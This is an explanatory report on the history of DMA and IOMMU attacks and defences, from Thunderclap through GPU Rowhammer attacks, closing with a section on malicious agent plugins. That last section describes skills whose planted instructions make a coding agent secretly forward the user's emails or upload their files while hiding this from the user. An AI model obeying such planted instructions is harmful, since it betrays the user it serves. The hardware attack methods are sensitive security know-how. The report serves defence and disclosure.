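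The code, published as xlab-uiuc's *F&S*, makes three changes to Linux. The kernel gives neighbouring buffers in a ring consecutive I/O virtual addresses, so their translations lie close together in the page table. It clears the IOMMU's separate caches of the table's upper levels only when those levels have changed, so the IOMMU can skip part of the page-table walk after a miss. It also unmaps a descriptor's buffers together, which saves processor time. If these results hold across ordinary servers, they largely remove the main argument for delayed clearing. Data on the same page as a buffer would still be exposed, because the method does not make mappings smaller.

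Address translation can slow embedded systems as well as network servers. Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, studied an Arm chip of the kind used in cars and robots, where several devices share a 64-entry IOTLB. Competition between devices made small transfers take up to 1.79 times as long, which could matter to a system that must respond by a deadline. On an experimental, open RISC-V chip, *Evaluating IOMMU-Based Shared Virtual Addressing for RISC-V Embedded Heterogeneous SoCs* (2025) found that translation added up to 80.8% to the running time of memory-heavy programs. A shared cache that also held the IOMMU's table entries cut this to under 2%. Much of the slowdown therefore seems to come from particular designs, though Kumar, Li and Etsion (2025), in *Rethinking IOMMU for Future IO Devices*, still called address translation a roadblock for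 the fastest devices.

### macOS turns the IOMMU on by default

Security researchers recognised the IOMMU's value as a defence well before most users benefited from it. In *Analyse de l'efficacité du service fourni par une IOMMU*, Lacombe, Lone Sang and colleagues (2010) called it necessary against attacks from peripherals, particularly FireWire devices, and examined how well VT-d protected Linux. But several Linux distributions left the IOMMU off at the time, so their users went without its protection.

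In 2012, Apple released macOS 10.8.2, which according to Markettos and colleagues was the first operating system to turn on the IOMMU by default to protect against malicious devices. Much of the early work on FireWire and Thunderbolt attacks had targeted Macs, so Apple had good reason to act early. Linux and FreeBSD still left the IOMMU off by default, and Markettos and colleagues thought this might be because it slowed the system down.

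The new default blocked a large share of existing attacks, and attack tool developers began to treat the problem as solved. Markettos and colleagues quote one who concluded that the IOMMU "does appear to provide protection against simple DMA attacks effectively". Work on PCILeech, a well-known attack tool, included the complaint "DMA does not work! what to do?"

An active IOMMU stopped the simple attack tools of this period because they searched memory for a password or a piece of kernel code to change, and so needed access to nearly all of it. They did not imitate a working network card, for which the operating system would have opened pages automatically. Researchers had suggested that shared pages and delayed clearing might be exploitable, but Markettos and colleagues knew of no published attack that used either weakness before their own study in 2019.

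## 2016 to 2019: the Thunderclap study of attacks that worked with the IOMMU on

In 2015, a group at Cambridge began to investigate what a malicious card could do if it behaved like ordinary hardware, instead of searching all of memory as earlier attack tools had. *Exploitation from malicious PCI Express peripherals* (Rothwell, 2019), a doctoral thesis completed in 2017, describes the early work. Markettos and colleagues began reporting their findings to vendors in 2016 and published them in February 2019 under the name Thunderclap. They showed that a card could get past the protection on macOS, FreeBSD and Linux with the IOMMU switched on. In each attack, the IOMMU correctly enforced the tables and settings that the operating system had given it, but those allowed too much access.

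### A card that worked as a network adapter

The group built the card from an FPGA and an Arm processor. The processor ran a software model of a common Intel Ethernet adapter, taken from QEMU, a program that simulates whole computers. All the operating systems they studied had a driver for this adapter. The card made the same memory requests as a real adapter and produced plausible network traffic, so the driver accepted it as one. Because the adapter was software, the researchers could easily add malicious behaviour to it.

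An earlier version of the card could only send memory requests. On FreeBSD with the IOMMU on, it couldn't reach any memory, because no driver had mapped any for it. When the card identified itself as an Intel adapter but didn't respond as one should, the driver gave up and created no mappings. Once the card responded correctly, the driver mapped buffers for it and put their addresses in the descriptor ring, as it would for any network card.

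The researchers tested nine machines: a Dell laptop, three Macs, and five desktop or server boards. They connected the card to the laptop and the Macs over Thunderbolt and to the others through PCI Express slots. Eight machines had Intel processors and one had an AMD, so the results are mainly evidence about Intel's IOMMU. The researchers did not test phones, although Android uses the Linux kernel and iOS shares its kernel with macOS.

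The Thunderclap team also fitted a card inside a Thunderbolt docking station, and designed but did not fully engineer versions for a charger and a projector. An attacker could instead take over the firmware of a card already in the computer, which would need no new hardware.

### Most systems left the IOMMU off

Markettos and colleagues investigated how each operating system used the IOMMU by reading documentation and source code and, where necessary, inspecting the page tables of running machines.

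| Operating system | IOMMU on by default | Page tables when on |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, 10 Home and Pro | No, not used | None |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | No, optional | One for all devices |
| macOS 10.10 to 10.13 | Yes | One for all devices |
| Linux (Ubuntu 16.04, Fedora 25, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1) | No | One per device |
| FreeBSD 11 and TrueOS 10.3 | No | One per device |

Windows 10 Enterprise used the IOMMU only for an optional feature that keeps secrets such as login credentials in a separate container. The IOMMU protected the container, but devices could still read and write almost all the memory of the main Windows system. Rothwell reports that turning the feature on took a very capable user a full day's work.

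Linux users had to turn on the IOMMU with a boot setting. Intel machines needed "intel_iommu", and the similarly named "iommu" setting did not activate the protection. Even Red Hat's version, which had a formal security certification, left the IOMMU off. FreeBSD barely documented its own setting, and one test machine would not start with the IOMMU on because its firmware had not listed every device that needed memory access. Some computers had no IOMMU, since Intel did not include one in its cheaper i3 and Pentium processors until late 2015.

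The simple card was enough to read and change memory on unprotected machines, much as FireWire attackers had done more than a decade earlier. For the other experiments, the researchers turned on the IOMMU wherever an operating system could use it to restrict devices.

### One table for every device on macOS

macOS used a single page table for all devices, so memory opened for one of them was open to all. It also opened its network buffers during startup and never closed them. According to Rothwell, this saved the cost of repeatedly clearing the IOTLB and made life easier for people writing drivers.

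In one test, the researchers set up a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic before it leaves the computer, over a Mac's own Ethernet adapter. They then plugged in their card, which found the unencrypted traffic in memory even though it was meant for the other adapter. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Struck by a Thunderbolt* (2019), the group's own summary, adds that a network card on macOS could read the contents of the display and keystrokes from a USB keyboard.

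macOS did have a list of approved Thunderbolt devices, but the card got past it by giving the identity of an adapter that Apple had used in one of its own computers.

Linux and FreeBSD used separate IOMMU tables for each device, which prevented a card from reading buffers that only another device could use but did not protect other data that shared a page with the card's own buffers.

### Kernel data on the same page as a packet

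On macOS and FreeBSD, the kernel stored packets in 256-byte blocks, sixteen to a page. Some blocks held both part of a packet and the kernel's metadata about it, which could include the address of a function the kernel would call when it had finished with the packet. The IOMMU controls access by whole pages, so a card with access to the packet could also change this address and choose which kernel code ran next.

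On macOS, the researchers used this to open a terminal with full administrator rights. macOS loads its kernel at a random offset to make such attacks harder, but two of its bundled drivers left a kernel address where every device could read it, which revealed the offset.

Accounts of the attack on FreeBSD differ. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, the card could start any program as administrator on both macOS and FreeBSD. Rothwell describes forcing FreeBSD to call its own crash routine, while Markettos and colleagues report that they could control which kernel function ran and conclude that this was enough to build a fuller attack. The weakness on FreeBSD is well established, but the detailed accounts give less support for the claim that the card could start any program there than they do for macOS.

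Linux kept the addresses of its functions on different pages from packet data, though Markettos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was for security or by accident. But it took the buffers for incoming packets from its general memory allocator. A 2 KiB buffer fills half a page, and the allocator could give the other half to any part of the kernel. On a Fedora desktop with a genuine Intel adapter, the researchers found that a table of functions for rewriting network addresses shared a page with a packet buffer. They concluded that a malicious card could change the table and divert traffic, but they did not report a working attack.

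The researchers found similar function addresses near network data on Windows. They used a debugger instead of the card to change an address and redirect Windows to its crash routine. This suggested that Windows would remain vulnerable even if Microsoft turned the IOMMU on.

### Mappings that stayed open too long

Linux removes a packet's mapping when the card reports that it has sent the packet. If the card never reports this, Linux treats the card as still busy and leaves the mapping open. Meanwhile, the kernel can reuse other parts of the page.

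With mappings held open in this way, the researchers' card read unencrypted VPN traffic and messages between programs on the same computer. Programs that manage login keys use the same kind of channel. The card also read kernel addresses that would have let an attacker defeat Linux's address randomisation.

Clearing the IOTLB immediately would not have helped here, because the kernel had not tried to withdraw the mapping. The shadow buffers that Markuze and colleagues had proposed would have exposed only the card's own traffic.

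### Addresses that devices declared already translated

PCI Express has an optional feature called Address Translation Services (ATS), which lets a device keep its own cache of address translations. The device asks for a translation once, then marks later requests as already translated so that the IOMMU doesn't have to repeat the work. This saves time, but it relies on the device to use only addresses the IOMMU has given it.

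Linux turned on ATS for any device that reported support for it. When the card did so, it gained unrestricted access to memory, even though the IOMMU was still nominally on. The real adapter that the card imitated does not support ATS.

Rothwell checked that ATS was responsible. When the card did not claim to support it, the computer rejected the same marked requests. Other researchers had suggested in 2010 that ATS might let a device bypass the IOMMU, but had not demonstrated it.

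This was the most complete failure in the study but not the most widespread, since only two of the nine machines, the Dell laptop and a server, supported ATS. FreeBSD and macOS did not use it, and Markettos and colleagues suspected that Windows didn't either. PCI Express also had a control that could block these requests, but it was off by default, possibly for performance reasons.

### Why drivers resemble system calls

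Markettos and colleagues compared the connection between a device and its driver to the system-call interface, through which programs make requests to the kernel. The MMU keeps a program out of the kernel's memory, but the program can still trigger a kernel bug with a malformed request. Similarly, an IOMMU can confine a device to its buffers, but the fully privileged driver still has to read and act on what the device puts there.

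Kernel programmers have hardened system calls over decades of attacks and testing, but driver authors generally assumed that the hardware was trustworthy. Most system calls also pass their arguments in processor registers, whereas drivers share live memory with devices, so a device may be able to change a value after the driver has checked it.

The attacker can also choose which driver to attack. The operating system selects a driver using the maker and model numbers that each PCI Express device reports, and it cannot check them independently. A malicious card can therefore present itself as whichever product has the weakest driver. If that driver comes with the operating system, the owner need never have bought the product.

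Rothwell's experience suggests that many drivers were not written to handle hostile devices. During development, the card's errors repeatedly crashed the computers it was connected to, because drivers often responded to an unexpected value by stopping the whole kernel. Rothwell thought that in many cases the operating system could have disabled the device instead.

Work by Gal Beniamini at Google in 2017, which Markettos and colleagues cite, also supports the comparison, because it shows that a device can become hostile long after its owner has checked and accepted it. Beniamini took over the firmware of phones' Wi-Fi chips by radio. The Android phones did not use the IOMMU, so the chip could attack the main operating system. iPhones did have one, but a flaw in how iOS handled the chip's descriptor rings let Beniamini change the mappings.

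Stronger identity checks would help only partly. Rothwell considered giving each trusted device a secret key to prove who made it, but was not convinced. A leaked key would let attackers imitate the product, and revoking it would disable genuine devices. Someone would also have to decide which manufacturers received keys, and people would still want to use older hardware without keys. Even a perfect identity check would not show whether an attacker had replaced the firmware on a genuine card.

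Thunderbolt already prompted users to approve devices, but the approval applied to the bridge between Thunderbolt and PCI Express, not to the card behind it. An attacker could replace the circuit board inside an approved dock without triggering a new prompt on Windows or macOS.

### Three recommendations

Markettos and colleagues recommended three changes to operating systems:

- Give a device access only to the data it needs, with the most restrictive permissions possible.
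- Completely remove each mapping before the computer processes or reuses the memory.
- Give each device its own I/O virtual address space, so that one malicious device cannot easily interfere with others.

Separate address spaces were the easiest to provide because they needed only small changes to the IOMMU's driver, and they had little effect on speed. Removing mappings promptly was also simple to program, but the time needed to clear the IOTLB made it unattractive on fast networks.

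The hardest defence was limiting each device to the data it needs. Programmers could easily keep buffers away from sensitive kernel tables by allocating the two from different pools of memory. But to fully separate each device's data from everything else, they would have to redesign network buffers and change many drivers, and the result would use more IOTLB entries. In 2019, Markettos and colleagues knew of no general solution that avoided a significant slowdown.

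Rothwell proposed changing the hardware instead. Each page-table entry would record where a buffer started within its page and how long it was. In the earlier example of a 1,500-byte packet, the IOMMU would then reject a write to the bytes before the buffer, even though they were on the same page. Rothwell estimated that the extra check would add at most 0.5% to main memory access time, or 2.6% if the device wrote directly to the processor's cache. These figures came from a calculation rather than a test, and they left out the extra pressure on the IOTLB from giving each buffer its own virtual page.

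### What Apple and FreeBSD did

In macOS 10.12.4, Apple fixed the attack that gave administrator's rights. It scrambled the function addresses using a secret number stored where devices couldn't reach it, and it moved the flags that an attacker needed to change to memory that devices couldn't reach either. Some digits of the original address were predictable, so the card could still produce a valid address within a limited part of the kernel. It could no longer make the kernel call that address, but it could still crash the computer.

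Markettos and colleagues would have preferred Apple to move the addresses to a separate page, as Linux had done. Apple seems to have considered such a change to its network code too invasive. Other data stored beside the packets remained exposed, and macOS 10.13, the latest version the study covered, still used one table for all devices.

The FreeBSD Project said its security responses did not cover malicious peripherals, but it was concerned and asked for a copy of the paper. One major laptop maker said it wanted to understand how to deal with the attacks before adding Thunderbolt to its laptops.

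Intel's *More Information on Thunderclap* (2019) was more reassuring. It stated that most up-to-date systems with kernel DMA protection had mitigated the problem, provided that users connected only trusted peripherals and prevented unauthorised physical access. Advice to use only trusted peripherals gives little help to someone borrowing a charger. Intel also pointed out that the researchers had not demonstrated successful attacks against systems with the new protections on. That was a fair description of the published experiments, but it did not show that the underlying weaknesses had gone. Microsoft had told the researchers that data sharing a page with a buffer was still a concern, and the researchers considered more substantial design changes necessary.

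Watson, who carried out the study with Markettos and colleagues, said in an October 2025 lecture that it had also led to changes in the specification for USB4, a successor to the USB and Thunderbolt connections of the time.

### Kernel DMA Protection on Windows

In 2018 Microsoft accepted that Windows should address DMA attacks, and Windows 10 version 1803 introduced Kernel DMA Protection, which used the IOMMU to restrict Thunderbolt devices. The feature needed firmware support, so installing version 1803 on an older laptop did not protect it unless the manufacturer also supplied a firmware update.

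Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection* describes how the feature works now. If a peripheral's driver supports DMA remapping, Microsoft's term for using I/O virtual addresses, Windows starts the peripheral and limits it to the memory assigned to it. Otherwise, Windows by default does not start a newly connected peripheral until an authorised user signs in or unlocks the screen. The peripheral then keeps working even if the user locks the screen again.

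The default works well against someone who plugs in a device while the owner is away, but less well against a malicious dock that the owner connects while working. If the dock identifies itself as a product with an incompatible driver, Windows starts it, presumably without confining it to a small set of mappings. Administrators can block devices with incompatible drivers completely.

Microsoft has extended the protection beyond Thunderbolt to other connections, including USB4 and CFexpress, a type of memory card that uses PCI Express. Microsoft's *Kernel DMA Protection (Memory Access Protection) for OEMs* also includes easily accessible M.2 slots inside the case, and requires manufacturers to put every device capable of DMA behind an IOMMU that is on by default. Windows Home is not on the list of supported editions. The protection starts only after Windows has loaded, so firmware has to protect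 against attacks during startup.

Drivers still have to opt in to DMA remapping. Since Windows version 24H2, developers have been able to do this for individual devices rather than only for a whole driver, according to Microsoft's *Enabling DMA remapping for device drivers*. Microsoft also says that Kernel DMA Protection does not cover FireWire, PC Card, CardBus or ExpressCard.

### Copied pages and no ATS on Linux

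Westerberg (2018), in *PCI / iommu / thunderbolt*, explained that firmware on the new Windows laptops usually relied on the IOMMU and turned off the older requirement to approve Thunderbolt devices. If Linux ran on such a laptop with the IOMMU off, any connected device could read and write memory almost without restriction.

Westerberg and another Intel engineer, Baolu Lu, therefore made Linux turn the IOMMU on automatically on these machines. The firmware identifies the external-facing ports, and Linux gives devices connected to them restricted mappings. Their design let internal devices keep using ordinary physical addresses, which avoided some of the overhead but gave no protection if an attacker took over the firmware of an internal card.

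They also disabled ATS for external devices. Westerberg (2018) called this a "big hammer" and said that Linux might later allow ATS selectively if the change hurt performance. These patches became part of Linux 5.0. Red Hat's tracking entry for Thunderclap, *kernel*, mentioned the patches and recorded that the problem had no CVE number, the usual public identifier for a security flaw.

The changes still left unrelated data on the same page as a buffer. Two weeks after the Thunderclap paper appeared, Intel's engineers posted *Bounce buffer for untrusted devices* (2019), the first version of a fix. Lu (2019), in *iommu*, described the ninth version that September. When an external device needs a buffer that does not fill whole pages, the kernel copies the data through an isolated page, much like the shadow buffers of 2016. Linux does this only for devices it marks as untrusted, so internal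 network cards avoid the overhead.

Early versions of the patches copied only the ends of a large buffer and mapped the full pages between them, as Markuze and colleagues had suggested. Robin Murphy, another kernel developer, pointed out that the kernel would then have to clear the IOTLB immediately after each transfer. From the fourth version onwards, the kernel copied the whole buffer, which made delayed clearing safe. Lu reported a small loss of performance that users did not notice, and the patches let people who trusted their devices turn copying off. Tom Murphy and Lu (2020), in *iommu*, later added the same protection to Linux's general IOMMU code, so it no longer depended on Intel's driver.

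Linux's security team had told Markettos and colleagues that these attacks were within its remit but hard to solve for every environment where people use Linux. The engineers making the changes were also under pressure to recover performance. The conference slides *Prevent DMA attacks from untrusted devices* (Lu, 2019) listed plans to relax immediate clearing and avoid unnecessary copying. Lu also wanted to bring back ATS in a secure form, because features that let devices share a program's virtual addresses depend on it.

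## 2020 to 2026: start-up gaps, SD Express cards and GPUs

The fixes that followed Thunderclap work only once the IOMMU is on, and it is off when a computer starts. The processor first runs firmware stored on the motherboard. On current PCs this firmware follows the UEFI standard, though many people still call it the BIOS. It prepares main memory, finds the devices on the PCI Express bus, then loads and starts the first part of the operating system. Until software sets up the IOMMU, devices can use physical addresses without any check.

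### The seconds before the IOMMU is on

If the firmware leaves the operating system to turn on the IOMMU, a card that can master the bus has several seconds of unrestricted access to memory. In that time, the card can change the operating system's code before it runs. The altered system then sets up the IOMMU itself, so the card doesn't need to defeat it later. To close the gap, the firmware has to turn the IOMMU on before any untrusted device can start a transfer, and keep it on until the operating system takes over.

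Ulf Frisk, the developer of PCILeech, had already exploited this gap in 2016 to recover disk encryption passwords from Macs, and Apple fixed it that December. In January 2020 the firmware security company Eclypsium showed, in *Direct Memory Access Attacks: A Walk Down Memory Lane*, that newer laptops had the same weakness. On a Dell XPS 13, its researchers reached memory through the Thunderbolt port without opening the case, because the default firmware settings allowed Thunderbolt devices to work during startup. On an HP ProBook 640, they had to open the case and replace the wireless card with their own device. The HP laptop checked its firmware for tampering before running it, but the device changed code in memory after that check. Dell and HP both issued firmware updates.

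In May 2020, Björn Ruytenberg of Eindhoven University of Technology published Thunderspy, an attack on another early safeguard, Thunderbolt's device approval. Approval relied on settings in the controller's own firmware. The controllers did not verify that firmware, so an attacker with physical access could rewrite it and bypass the security checks, as Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) summarise in *GPUBreach*, a study of graphics processors. Ruytenberg needed a few minutes alone with a laptop and had to open its case. On a machine without an active IOMMU, nothing else then prevented the attacker's device from accessing memory. Laptops with Kernel DMA Protection were much less exposed, because the IOMMU restricts a device whether or not it has been approved.

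### Firmware that reported protection it had not turned on

By 2025 many motherboards offered IOMMU protection during startup, but on some of them it didn't work. That December the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about security flaws, described the problem in *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025). The firmware indicated that DMA protection was active but failed to configure and enable the IOMMU early in startup. A malicious PCI Express card could therefore read or change memory before the operating system's defences loaded.

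Falsely reporting that protection is on is worse in one respect than having no protection, because it misleads administrators who check and software that relies on the firmware's report. Even if the operating system later sets up the IOMMU correctly, it may already be running code that a card has altered.

Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of the video game company Riot Games found the flaw. The company was presumably looking for such flaws because some players cheat in online games by using DMA cards to read the game's memory. CERT/CC's notice covered 24 companies. It listed four motherboard makers, ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI, as affected, and six companies, including Intel, AMD and the server maker Supermicro, as unaffected. The other 14, among them Dell, HP and Lenovo, had the status "unknown", so the notice can't be used to estimate reliably how many computers had the flaw.

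ASUS named 13 Intel chipsets whose boards were affected. Its customers had to install new firmware and set the "IOMMU DMA Protection" option to "Enable with Full Protection", so the update alone might not have given them the full benefit. GIGABYTE's list included boards for both Intel and AMD processors.

GIGABYTE rated the flaw medium severity, 6.8 out of 10, while the UAE Cyber Security Council called the ASUS version high. The attacker has to connect a device to the machine before it starts, so the flaw is a minor worry for a desktop in a locked office. It would be more serious for a laptop left overnight in a hotel room, although this notice concerned motherboards.

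### SD Express puts PCI Express in a memory card slot

An ordinary SD card exchanges messages with the computer, much as a USB stick does, and never supplies a memory address. SD Express, which the SD Association introduced in 2018 to make the cards faster, adds a PCI Express connection to the same card format. The first version could move about 985 megabytes a second, more than seven times CardBus's peak, and also let the card master the bus.

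In December 2024 the security company Positive Technologies described an attack it named DaMAgeCard, which works through such a reader. A card starts in the older SD mode, and the reader can then switch it to PCI Express. The researchers' device went through this switch and then read and wrote the computer's memory over PCI Express. This is the same problem that CardBus laptops had.

An SD Express card in PCI Express mode is subject to the same IOMMU checks as any other PCI Express device, so DaMAgeCard did not reveal a new weakness in the IOMMU. An operating system that confines Thunderbolt devices could confine the card too, if the manufacturer has put the reader behind the IOMMU and the firmware identifies the reader as an externally accessible port. Owners can't easily find out whether their laptop meets both conditions. SD Express readers were still rare in 2024, which limited the danger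 but also meant that few people had tested them.

### Memory errors that let a program take over a GPU

The attacks described so far required someone to plug in a device or take over one already installed. In 2026 researchers showed that an ordinary program could take over a GPU by exploiting a physical weakness in its memory.

Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges arranged in rows. Activating one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charge in neighboring rows and flip bits there. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let a program change data it has no permission to write.

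Researchers had studied Rowhammer in processors' main memory for more than a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card. The attack flipped eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a card common in workstations and cloud servers. Flipping bits in machine-learning models stored on the card reduced their accuracy by up to 80%, but the damage did not extend beyond the card.

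The later studies targeted the GPU's page tables. A GPU has its own MMU, with a table for each program. NVIDIA cards store these tables in GPU memory that Rowhammer can disturb, and an entry can refer to either GPU memory or the computer's main memory. A program that corrupts its own table in the right way can gain control of the table and then direct the GPU to any address the hardware will accept.

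The attacker in these studies needs only permission to run code on the GPU, and has no administrator rights or physical access to the machine. Cloud customers have that permission, and some agent plugins might too.

### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Two teams used this approach to reach main memory. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, tested 25 NVIDIA cards from two generations and found that nearly all of their RTX A6000s were vulnerable. They flipped an average of 129 bits per memory bank (a section of a chip), about 64 times as many as the 2025 study. From an ordinary user's program on the GPU, they gained read and write access to all of the host computer's memory.

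In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues found more than 1,100 flipped bits on an RTX 3060, a desktop graphics card. They also accessed the host's memory and gained administrator rights.

Both attacks worked with the IOMMU off. The Hacker News (2026) mentioned this condition only for GeForge, but Andrew Kwong, one of the GDDRHammer researchers, confirmed in *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026) that an IOMMU could block their attack too. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) distinguished both from a third attack that worked with the IOMMU on.

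According to Kwong, computers still ship with the IOMMU off in the BIOS for compatibility and speed. Turning it on may not be enough, because the Linux changes of 2018 exempted devices inside the case. On a desktop these include the graphics card, so a machine set up that way would presumably not have confined its GPU.

### GPUBreach and the driver that trusted its own card

In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto described the third attack. They assumed that the IOMMU was on and limited the GPU to memory that its driver had opened. They used an RTX A6000 with error correction off, which was also the default at two cloud companies they checked. Their program took control of the GPU's page tables and eventually gained a root shell, a command prompt with full control of the computer.

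The IOMMU worked correctly throughout. It confined the GPU to a limited region of main memory, where the driver and the card exchange messages. Normally only the card's management hardware writes the card's messages, and the driver used them without checking them. Once the attacker's program could write there too, it put in a false value that made the driver copy more data than its buffer could hold. The excess went into kernel memory that the GPU itself could not have reached. The IOMMU did not block this write because it does not check writes made by the driver.

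Thunderclap had warned in 2019 that drivers were open to attack in this way. Its attacks needed a purpose-built card, while the Toronto group needed only a user's program. The group contrasted its work with earlier attacks "that require driver bugs", but NVIDIA's driver seems to have had bugs too. The group found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU unchecked, and most people would call it a bug when a kernel driver copies data without checking the length. Lin and colleagues themselves refer elsewhere to "driver vulnerabilities".

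The attacker also had to learn some kernel addresses by separate, known methods, and first had to find suitable weak spots in the card's memory. A search of six memory banks took about 21 hours and found 34 flipped bits, nine of them usable. Once a usable bit was found, taking over the GPU took less than 20 seconds. The GPU needed a reset after the full attack, but the kernel kept running normally.

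The researchers demonstrated the complete attack with real memory errors only on the RTX A6000. But a range of driver versions had the weakness, and the researchers confirmed it on a laptop GPU and a server GPU by simulating the flipped bits. An attacker who found another way to take over one of those GPUs could use the driver weakness for the second half of the attack.

Two further experiments did not involve main memory, so the IOMMU can't prevent either attack. In one, the researchers recovered another program's private encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts by reading it from GPU memory during the fraction of a millisecond that it was there. In the other, they changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library on the card, and the accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. For a cloud company that lets several customers share one GPU,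 these results may matter as much as the root shell.

Lin and colleagues recommended that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted, copy each message to memory the GPU cannot reach, and check the sizes there before using them. Keeping page tables well away from ordinary data in GPU memory would make the first half of the attack harder. The researchers told NVIDIA about the problem in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

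### GPUThor and error correction

After the 2025 study, NVIDIA had recommended a set of measures to owners of the RTX A6000, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. The main one was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. On these cards, ECC can repair one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two. Many owners leave it off because it uses about 6% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%.

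ECC was enough to stop GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach because they produced too few errors for several to fall in the same block. In September the Toronto group reported a stronger attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which produced about 114,000 flipped bits per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With ECC off, the time needed to find a usable error and take control of the GPU fell from almost 22 hours to about a minute.

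They then turned ECC on and attacked four memory banks of the same card. The card detected 94 errors it could not correct. In one other case, three bits flipped together, and ECC treated this as a single error, changed the wrong bit and let the program continue.

That one undetected error was enough to take full control of the computer even with the IOMMU on, because the attacker had time to use the driver weakness from GPUBreach. After a detected error, the card shuts down all running programs, but this can take up to 10 milliseconds. In that time, the researchers could reach main memory and gain root access if the IOMMU was off, but they did not manage to with it on.

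| Attack | Card used to attack the host | ECC | IOMMU off | IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | All host memory | Blocked, according to its researchers |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 | Off | All host memory, root access | Blocked, according to its researchers |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | Also vulnerable | Root access through the driver |
| GPUThor, undetected error | RTX A6000 | On | Also vulnerable | Root access through the driver |
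| GPUThor, detected error | RTX A6000 | On | Root access | Not demonstrated |

The result with both protections on comes from a single error in one card. It proves that the combination can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed. The RTX A5000 might be easier to attack, since it produced two such triple errors with ECC off and far more double errors than the A6000. The researchers rented that card from a cloud company that did not let them turn ECC on.

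Even without reaching the host, an attacker could disable the GPU temporarily. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each made the card unusable until a reset. On a cloud server, recovery can take up to 20 minutes.

Lin and colleagues flipped no bits on the cards they tested that use HBM, the stacked memory in most data-centre GPUs, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000, but they were careful not to call those cards safe. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* pointed out that NVIDIA had not said whether the attack affects the A100, a data-centre GPU used to train many AI models. The A100 uses HBM, so the published tests give some reassurance, but they don't establish whether it is vulnerable.

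NVIDIA learned of GPUThor in April 2026 and asked the researchers to wait until 25 August, when it planned to release a security notice. The Next Web reported that owners of cards already in use would have to rely on NVIDIA's earlier advice to turn on ECC. ECC still helps because it blocks the four earlier attacks and leaves an attacker searching for much rarer errors. Lin and colleagues needed about four days to find a usable one. Turning on the IOMMU as well closes the route through detected errors, as far as anyone has shown.

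Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and an undetected error does not trigger the card's repair system. More complete remedies require hardware changes, either stronger error correction or memory that counts how often each row is activated and refreshes its neighbours in time. Neither would make the driver check its messages, but NVIDIA could add those checks in software for cards already in use.

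## 2023 to 2026: agent plugins with the user's full rights, and the first sandboxes for them

A local agent plugin usually starts with the user's own rights, so it can reach the user's data immediately. GPUBreach, by contrast, took hours of searching to find a memory error that let a program reach the rest of the computer.

### From hosted add-ons to local code

The first popular chatbot add-ons did not have the user's full rights. In 2023 OpenAI began letting outside developers connect their services to ChatGPT, and later that year it let users build customised versions of the chatbot, called GPTs. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPTs run on servers, so a malicious one cannot directly reach the files on a user's computer, though it can still misuse what people type into it. The paper cites a survey of 755,297 GPTs in which 2,051 broke OpenAI's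 rules, for example by leaking private data.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol on 25 November 2024. Developers could publish local MCP servers as packages, which brought third-party code onto users' own machines. In October 2025, Anthropic added skills to its coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI also support them. Within three months, public directories listed more than 98,000 skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) later reported over 1.6 million on a single directory.

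Local plugins get the user's rights because a program launched by another program normally runs under the same user account. An agent runs under the account of the person who started it, so its MCP servers and the scripts in its skills do too. They also normally receive a copy of the agent's environment variables, which are settings where programmers often keep the keys to online services.

Plugins need some of this access to do their jobs. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to work out what access 296 popular MCP servers needed. About 83% needed to connect to the network, 80% to read environment variables, 74% to read files and 49% to write them. But a server that needs one folder typically gets the whole home directory, and one that needs a single website can contact any site. The paper gives the example of a supposed Google Maps server whose code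 replaces Google's address with an attacker's, with no sign of this in the tool's description.

### How researchers narrowed 98,380 skills to 157

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two directories, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. These sites list skills published on GitHub, and neither site vetted them.

The researchers first searched for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects stored keys or sends data to an outside address. Simple text matching works on code but not on free-form instructions, so they also had GPT-5.2 look for passages that tried to override the user's wishes or hide something. This left 4,287 skills that matched at least one pattern.

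Many of these were innocent, because an honest skill may also need to read a key to log in to a service. The researchers therefore ran all 4,287 in isolated containers containing fake keys, and recorded every network connection, file access and system call. They tried several requests on each skill, with a limit of 60 seconds per run. In these tests, 762 skills did something suspicious. Two researchers then independently reviewed each one and confirmed 157 as deliberately malicious. The directories later removed all 157.

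About 70% of the malicious skills downloaded and ran code from elsewhere, mostly to steal credentials, without trying to override the agent's instructions. A smaller group targeted the agent itself. One email skill contained instructions for the agent to copy every message to an attacker and never mention it to the user. Another was a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines that caused the user's files to be uploaded to a stranger's server. Liu and colleagues found 84% of the harmful elements in the written instructions rather than in scripts, so a scanner that reads only code would miss most of them.

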